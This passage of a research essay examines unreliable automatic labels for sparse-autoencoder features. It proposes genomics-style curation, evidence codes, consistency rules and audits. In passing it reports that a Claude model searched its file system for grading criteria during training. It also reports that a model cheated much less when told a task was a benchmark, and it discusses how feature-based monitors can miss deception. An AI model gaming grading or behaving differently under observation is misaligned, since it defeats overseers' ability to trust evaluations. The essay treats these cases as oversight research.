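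Outsiders are unlikely to notice such a fault. Anthropic published example texts for the main features in the Sonnet 4.5 experiments, along with the tokens that each feature promotes. Readers can judge whether a label fits the examples but can't test the feature on new text, which is how researchers found many of the errors in public labels. One feature is numbered 1,016,802, so the dictionary probably contains far more features than the few that readers can see. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* examined how transparent and verifiable Anthropic's reporting was, but did not set out to evaluate the models.

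### Whether behavioural tests can decide

One defence of imperfect labels is that features only suggest hypotheses, which behavioural tests then confirm or reject. This is roughly how Anthropic monitored the training of Mythos Preview. Software flagged a transcript if a feature linked to a concept such as deception was more active than in 99% of a comparison set. A Claude model then sorted the flagged transcripts, and people read the most worrying ones. In one of these, the model searched the file system for the criteria for grading its work. Anyone can see this from the commands it ran, whatever the feature's label. If a wrong label causes a false alarm, it mainly wastes some reading time.

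Behaviour also seems to influence Anthropic's overall conclusions more than features do. In 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low", because incidents during cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain.

The defence doesn't work for transcripts that no feature flags, since this process gives nobody a reason to read them. If the dictionary lacks a feature for some kind of deception, or has one that often fails to activate, deceptive transcripts can go unflagged, which leaves no hypothesis to test. An assessment may then look reassuring because it reports few flagged transcripts, even though the features missed the deception.

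Safety assessments also depend only weakly on features when the question is whether a model behaves differently during tests, because researchers can study this to some extent without them. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that it often cheated on, then added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Cheating fell from 34% to 7%, compared with a fall from 57% to 53% for the earlier Fable 5.1. The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice describes the results as very tentative.

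Such a comparison measures only the effect of telling a model about a test. A model that already suspected a test on its own might behave well with or without the extra line, and evaluators would wrongly conclude that suspicion made no difference.

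## Correction practices from genomics applied to feature dictionaries

Biologists have tried several ways to limit wrong annotations, correct them and stop them from spreading. Some would suit feature dictionaries almost unchanged and take very little effort, while others need information that feature hosts don't yet collect.

### What the hosts already record

The Neuronpedia page for feature 11501, in a layer-20 dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, already has much of what a correction system needs. It names the dictionary file and the source of each of the feature's three labels, which are all about species or biological classification. It also gives the dictionary's context size (1,024 tokens) and the length of the texts used for the page (128 tokens). Visitors can comment on a feature or add it to a list, though nobody had done either for this one.

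Neuronpedia documents some labelling methods better than others. Its *np_max-act-logits* page links to a fixed version of the labelling code, so readers can see exactly which instructions the model received. Its page for the older OpenAI-based method links only to the code repository and mentions the main branch's default prompts, which can change.

Hugging Face keeps a history of changes to the files it hosts, but users can easily load a file without specifying a version. For example, the sample code on Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it* page loads a dictionary through SAELens by release and name, without a file version. If Google replaced the file, the same code would normally load the new one.

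| Information | Where users can find it now |
|---|---|
| Label method and model | Neuronpedia |
| Label scores | Neuronpedia, but many labels have none |
| Dictionary file | Neuronpedia (path), Hugging Face (file and history) |
| Fault reports | Neuronpedia comments, Hugging Face discussions |
| Date of a label and whether anyone checked it | Not on the feature page |
| Known counterexamples | No field for them |
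| Results of changing the feature | Visitors can run tests, but the page doesn't list results |
| Papers that used the feature | Not on the feature page |

### Evidence codes

Every Gene Ontology (GO) annotation has an evidence code. The Gene Ontology Consortium's *Guide to GO evidence codes* defines more than 20, and four of them have fairly natural equivalents for features:

| GO code | Basis of the annotation | Equivalent for a feature label |
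|---|---|---|
| IDA, direct assay | An experiment on the gene or its product | Someone tested the label on new text or changed the feature's strength |
| ISS, sequence similarity | A similar sequence | Someone copied the label from a similar feature |
| IBA, biological ancestor | An evolutionary tree, traceable to experiments | Someone copied the label along a recorded chain from a tested feature |
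| IEA, electronic annotation | Software, without individual review | A model wrote the label and nobody checked it |

Most Neuronpedia labels would belong in the last row. So did more than 98% of GO annotations when Škunca, Altenhoff and Dessimoz (2012), in *Quality of Computationally Inferred Gene Ontology Annotations*, used the codes to check whether electronic annotations deserved their poor reputation. They compared a 2008 release of the largest GO annotation database with one from 2011 and calculated

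$$\text{reliability}=\frac{\text{confirmed}}{\text{confirmed}+\text{contradicted}+\text{removed}}$$

New experiments confirmed or contradicted some of the old annotations, and curators removed others. The reliability scores excluded unchanged annotations. Reliability averaged 0.52 for electronic annotations and 0.33 for those that curators had made without direct experimental evidence. Most of the gap came from a single evidence code, because curators had withdrawn many mouse annotations after doubts arose about some of the papers behind them. Without that code, the average for the curators' annotations rose to 0.58.

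These figures are rough. Curators rarely record that a protein lacks a function, which makes the annotations look more reliable, while counting every removal as an error makes them look less reliable. But the evidence codes let the team find one bad group of annotations and see that many users were probably too suspicious of another. The wiki version of the Gene Ontology Consortium's *Guide to GO Evidence Codes* warns against using the codes to measure quality, since an experiment can be poor and a computational prediction can be right.

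Adding a code to a new label would take almost no work. *Key challenges for the creation and maintenance of specialist protein resources* (Holliday, Bairoch and colleagues, 2015) reports that adding codes to old records is usually slow because curators have to cross-check the data. This would be easier on Neuronpedia, which already stores the method behind each label and could mark all the unreviewed ones automatically.

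### Labels that claim no more than the evidence supports

Holliday and colleagues describe a cautious policy called "under annotation". For instance, a database might copy an enzyme's function to a new sequence only if the sequence is very similar to the enzyme's and matches the whole active site. This produces far fewer but better annotations. GO limits caution with an automatic rule against annotations too general to be informative.

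The policy needs some adjustment for features. A lactate oxidase is also an oxidase, so the more general protein annotation is always safer. A broader feature label can be riskier because it covers more inputs. Changing "the year 2000" to "years" implies that the feature also responds to 1999 and 2001. A cautious label would cover only the inputs that someone has tested.

Parkhamchuk and Payne report that the broad label "month names in temporal contexts" scored 95% on detection and 99% on fuzzing for one feature, while "function words in narrative text" scored 39% and 68% for another. A dictionary host could keep a short label for searching and list the tested inputs in a separate field. This would also keep careful labels from losing points in the usual scoring tests.

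### A curated set and curators who can overrule submitters

In November 2014 UniProt had about 89 million entries, of which curators had reviewed just over half a million. Schnoes and colleagues found very low error rates in Swiss-Prot, the reviewed part, which is the best evidence that this arrangement works. However, Holliday and colleagues report that more than 70% of the reviewed proteins were annotated based on their similarity to a protein of known function, not on tests of the protein itself.

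A curated set can remain useful even if it grows more slowly than the automatic one. *LAFA* (Phan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Swiss-Prot has stayed between 550,000 and 580,000 sequences for the past ten years. Curation mainly requires expert time, and many specialist protein databases depend on a single laboratory with little or no dedicated funding. A feature host could start with the features that published papers rely on, which are a tiny share of the total.

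Its curators would also need the authority to choose between labels. Neuronpedia has two labels from Gemini 2.0 Flash for feature 11785 of a transcoder, which is similar to an SAE. An older labeling method produced a long list that includes mathematical and "farming-related references", and a newer one produced "Code and numbers". A curator could test both labels, mark one as preferred and keep the other visible.

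GO follows a similar policy for its vocabulary terms. It stopped merging terms in 2022 and now marks an old term as obsolete, with a link to its replacement where there is one. *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026* (Aleksander, Balhoff and colleagues, 2025) reports that GO withdrew 4,173 terms in about three years. Keeping the old version matters because curators make mistakes too. Goudey and colleagues point to strong disagreement between human annotators about protein functions.

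### Automatic consistency rules

Some errors become obvious when two annotations appear together. In *Term Matrix*, Wood, Carbon and colleagues (2020) looked for pairs of biological processes that the same gene is unlikely to take part in, such as transfer RNA metabolism and protein folding. They counted the genes annotated with both processes, and if there were only a few such genes, they inspected the annotations.

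Curators had annotated the protein SLBP as taking part in DNA replication. Cells that make too little SLBP get stuck at the stage when they copy their DNA, but only as an indirect effect of another problem. Someone who changes a feature's strength and watches the output could likewise mistake an indirect effect for a direct one.

When two GO terms had no genes in common after the corrections, the team could make a rule against annotating a gene with both. Rules can list exceptions. One rule forbids annotating a gene with both transfer RNA metabolism and DNA recombination unless the gene also takes part in isotype switching, which changes the type of antibody an immune cell makes. Another exempts a single worm gene that resulted from a fusion.

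By 2020, the team had written 107 rules and corrected 289 manual annotations and more than 52,700 automatic ones. Most of the corrections to automatic annotations came from fixing 19 wrong links in the vocabulary, which affected over 45,000 annotations in the database behind GO's own tools and over two million in a larger one. Correcting an error near its source can therefore fix many annotations at once, though these numbers don't measure how many errors remain.

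Writing the rules was slow because curators had to trace many apparent violations back to the original publications, but maintaining them takes little work. The system reports each violation to the curators of the database that supplied the annotation, who either correct the annotation or provide evidence for an exception.

Simple rules could catch several of the faults already found in feature dictionaries:

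- Reject a label if the labelling model wrote that it had too little information, as GPT-4 Turbo did for one GPT-2 neuron.
- Flag a feature if its labels have little in common. Feature 11501 would pass and feature 11785 would not. Feature 11384 might need a person to decide, since its Neuronpedia labels range from "Alphanumeric strings" to "symbols and code fragments".
- Flag settings that seem to conflict. The page for feature 11501 gives the architecture as "jumprelu", which has a threshold for each feature, but the activation function as "relu", which doesn't. This may be a harmless leftover, but software that relied on the second setting would ignore the thresholds.
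- Warn users who apply a dictionary to a different model or to longer texts than it was trained on.

The last rule resembles GO's check that an annotation suits the species, which would flag a fish gene annotated with lactation. This rule might have saved Bloom and Marks much of their search for the 128-token limit. The rule about conflicting labels is weaker because it misses any error that all the labels share.

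### Removing old automatic annotations

GO treats automatic annotations as temporary. The Gene Ontology Consortium's *GORULE violations assigned by cgd*, a report on one contributing database, lists a rule that electronic annotations should be less than a year old. The Consortium's *Annotation Rule Engine (Archived)* page describes checking software that removed older ones. An annotation therefore lasts only if software keeps producing it, and if someone corrects the mapping behind it, the old result eventually disappears.

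Other rules remove annotations based on retracted papers and repair those that use withdrawn terms. In the Gene Ontology Consortium's *gorule report*, all 40 datasets had at least 25 annotations to withdrawn or merged terms, and nine had more than 1,000.

Škunca and colleagues found that electronic annotations became steadily more reliable across releases, but the methods that produced them were also changing, so it is hard to say how much the one-year limit has helped.

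An expiry rule would be affordable for labels. Relabelling the 50 million features and other directions on Neuronpedia would cost roughly $43,000 at EleutherAI's estimate of about 1,300 US dollars for 1.5 million GPT-2 features, though larger models might cost more. Each label would need a visible date, and Neuronpedia would have to decide what to do with labels from its older method. It describes the newer method as an improvement, but the first label on the page for feature 11501 still comes from the older one. Archiving expired labels would be better than deleting them, because papers may have used them. New labels could repeat old mistakes if the labelling model is given the same examples.

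### Blind community tests

In the Critical Assessment of Function Annotation (CAFA), researchers predict the functions of proteins before anyone has recorded the answers in the database, so a program can't have learned them from it. The organisers publish a list of sequences and collect predictions by a deadline. They then wait, usually four to six months, while curators add new experimental annotations, and score the predictions against these.

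*The CAFA challenge reports improved protein function prediction and new functional annotations* describes only slight gains in two of the three types of prediction in the challenge's third round, although experiments linked to that round produced new annotations for more than 1,000 genes. For the fourth round, Ramola, De Paolis Kaluza and colleagues (2026), in *On the state of protein function prediction*, evaluated 148 methods from 70 groups and found clear improvement since the second round. *Advances in protein function prediction from the fifth CAFA challenge* reports better results than in any earlier round and attributes these partly to protein language models and more experimental annotations. The competition probably helped too, but the size of its effect is unknown.

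CAFA has also helped keep weak predictions out of a shared database. The GO Consortium works with the organisers to evaluate new AI methods, but still excludes the methods' predictions because they aren't precise enough. In *The field of protein function prediction as viewed by different domain scientists*, 60% of biocurators and 80% of computational biologists called CAFA highly useful. The sixth round offered $50,000 in prizes (Friedberg 2025, *The Sixth Critical Assessment of protein Function Annotation*), and running it also took the organisers' time.

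A correct prediction counts as wrong if nobody confirms it during the waiting period. Phan and colleagues built LAFA partly to deal with this problem. It stores prediction programs in sealed packages and retests them whenever new data appear, about every eight weeks. It began with three methods, four simple baselines and 7,401 proteins.

A blind test of feature labels would be much quicker, since the organisers could get the answers by running the model on hidden texts. These texts should include passages that almost fit a label and passages in less common languages. The dictionary should be new and unpublished, because a labelling model might have been trained on Neuronpedia's labels. The test would also need simple baselines, such as a label that just names the token on which the feature is most often active, because a labelling method that can't beat this adds little. Scores vary so much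 between random draws of examples that the organisers would have to use many features and repeat the draw.

### A full record for one Gemma feature

Feature 11 in a layer-20 dictionary for Gemma 2 2B shows why a label and a score aren't enough. The automatic label described the text on which the feature is active and scored 85.5% on detection. A human expert concluded that the feature anticipates words related to applications, but that label scored only 55%. Parkhamchuk and Payne think the human label is right, yet a host that displayed the highest-scoring label would show the automatic one.

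The table shows what a fuller record could contain, based on Parkhamchuk and Payne's post and Neuronpedia's settings for its layer-20 dictionary. The evidence codes and statuses are suggestions.

| Field | Entry for feature 11 |
|---|---|
| Dictionary | google/gemma-scope-2b-pt-res, layer 20, 16,384 features |
| Sparsity version | Not in the post; Neuronpedia's copy averages 71 active features |
| File version | Not recorded |
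| Text source | 30 million tokens of MiniPile for the automatic label; the Pile for Neuronpedia's examples |
| Context length | 1,024 tokens for the dictionary; 128 for Neuronpedia's examples |
| Label A | Describes the input; Delphi with Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Evidence and status of A | Automatic; detection 85.5%; disputed |
| Label B | Anticipates words related to applications; human expert |
| Evidence and status of B | Expert judgement; detection 55%; preferred, pending an intervention test |
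| Known counterexamples | None recorded |
| Intervention result | Experts could use steering, but the post gives no result for this feature |
| Dependent papers | Parkhamchuk and Payne's comparison; others unknown |

Omitting the sparsity version matters because Google trained each version separately, so feature 11 in one is unrelated to feature 11 in another. The experts and the software almost certainly used the same version, since their labels for feature 1 both mention "so far", but readers shouldn't have to infer this from the labels.

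Two tests would fill the most important gaps. A researcher could write passages that fit label A and record any that fail to activate the feature. The researcher could also strengthen and suppress the feature, then measure how the probability of application-related words changes. The record should include the strength used, because Parkhamchuk and Payne found that steering worked best at a strength of about 2 to 3 and produced gibberish at higher values.

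### How a correction would reach dependent papers

GO archives its releases with permanent identifiers and asks users to cite the one they used, so readers can find out which data a paper relied on. This can work even when the citation contains an error. For example, Aleksander and colleagues misprint the date of one release as 2025-11-03, but the link beside it shows that they mean 2022.

Neuronpedia could give each version of a label a similar identifier and include it in every download. Suppose that AxBench had taken one of its concepts from label A. A correction could then travel in four steps:

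1. A curator marks label A as superseded, gives the reason and links it to label B.
2. Neuronpedia looks up who has registered a use of label A, finds AxBench's dataset and notifies its maintainers.
3. The maintainers mark the concept in their dataset and notify registered users, such as the team behind *MetaSteer*.
4. Each team checks whether the error affects its results and adds a note to its paper if it does.

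The notice should explain what was wrong so that each team can tell whether it needs to change anything. A team that used only the text of label A may not need to, unlike a team that used the label to judge feature 11 itself.

This works only if people register what they use. About 73% of GenBank's bacterial records list a source. If people registered their use at the same rate, a correction would reach 73% of direct users but only 53% of those one step further away (0.73 × 0.73). Automatic registration at download would help, as would a journal or conference rule requiring authors to list the identifiers. Holliday and colleagues recommend similar rules for protein data, because crystallographers already have to deposit their data before they can publish. For older papers, Neuronpedia would have to search for feature numbers and links.

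### Checking a random sample

A host doesn't need to check every label to find out whether a dictionary's labels are mostly right. If a share p of the labels is wrong, the chance that n random ones are all right is

$$(1-p)^n$$

If 5% of a dictionary's labels are wrong, the chance of finding no failures in a random sample of 59 is 4.8%. So someone who checks 59 random labels and finds no failures can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the dictionary's labels are wrong. Supporting the same claim with one failure takes a sample of 93, and with two failures it takes 124. They have to choose the sample size in advance, because otherwise they could keep checking until the result looked good.

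Even a dictionary with only 2% wrong labels would get through 59 checks without a failure just 30% of the time. Current labels would probably fail quickly, since Parkhamchuk and Payne rejected 19 of 50. If those 50 had been a random sample, the true failure rate would probably lie between about 26% and 52%. An auditor should also decide beforehand whether a badly written label counts as wrong.

Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent cost $0.39 to $1.70 per feature. It wrote labels as well as testing them, so these prices are only a rough guide to the cost of checking existing ones:

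| What the agent checks | Features | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One random sample | 59 | $23 to $100 |
| A sample from each of 400 dictionaries | 23,600 | $9,200 to $40,100 |
| Every feature in a dictionary of 16,384 | 16,384 | $6,400 to $27,900 |
| Everything searchable on Neuronpedia | 50 million | $19.5 million to $85 million |

The size of the sample doesn't depend on the size of the dictionary, so a dictionary with a million features takes no more work to audit than a small one.

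The agent also needs checking. In several runs it found a correct label partway through and then replaced it with a worse one. If it notices only half of the wrong labels, finding no errors in 59 checks supports an error rate below 10% rather than below 5%. People would have to recheck some of its verdicts to estimate how many errors it misses, and their time would probably cost more than the agent.

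Safety-relevant features need a separate audit. Suppose a dictionary of 16,384 features has 50 whose labels mention deception, harm or testing. A random sample of 59 features has about an 83% chance of including none of them. All 50 labels could be wrong even if the error rate for the whole dictionary was only 0.3%. Checking all 50 would cost between $20 and $85, so there is little reason to check only a sample. But this audit would miss any feature that responds to deception but has an unrelated label. To find those, auditors should also run the model on deceptive and honest texts and check the features whose activity differs most between the two.

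### Whether curation is worth the effort

Features, like protein records, are multiplying much faster than anyone could curate them by hand. Curators can still help if they concentrate on the records that many people use and on the rules that produce the others. User reports would help them find errors, although Holliday and colleagues warn that a database can receive more reports than it can handle. Most labels would remain unchecked, but users could at least see which ones.

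A stronger objection is that dictionaries may be replaced too soon to justify the work of correcting them. Google DeepMind (2024) released Gemma Scope on 31 July 2024, and McDougall and colleagues released Gemma Scope 2 less than 17 months later. Newer methods, such as natural language autoencoders, are now the most prominent on Neuronpedia's home page, so researchers may eventually stop using SAEs for many tasks.

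People keep using a dictionary after a newer one appears. Gemma Scope 2 covers Gemma 3, so anyone studying Gemma 2 still needs the first release. Researchers were still publishing work based on Bloom's GPT-2 dictionaries in 2026, two years after their release. A $100 audit is worth the money if it saves one researcher a few hours.

The objection does apply to carefully handwritten labels, which are of little use once people abandon the dictionary. Hosts should put most of their effort into things they can reuse, such as consistency rules, test passages and the software that registers uses. Handwritten labels make sense mainly for features that support a published result or a safety decision, since the result or decision can outlast the dictionary.
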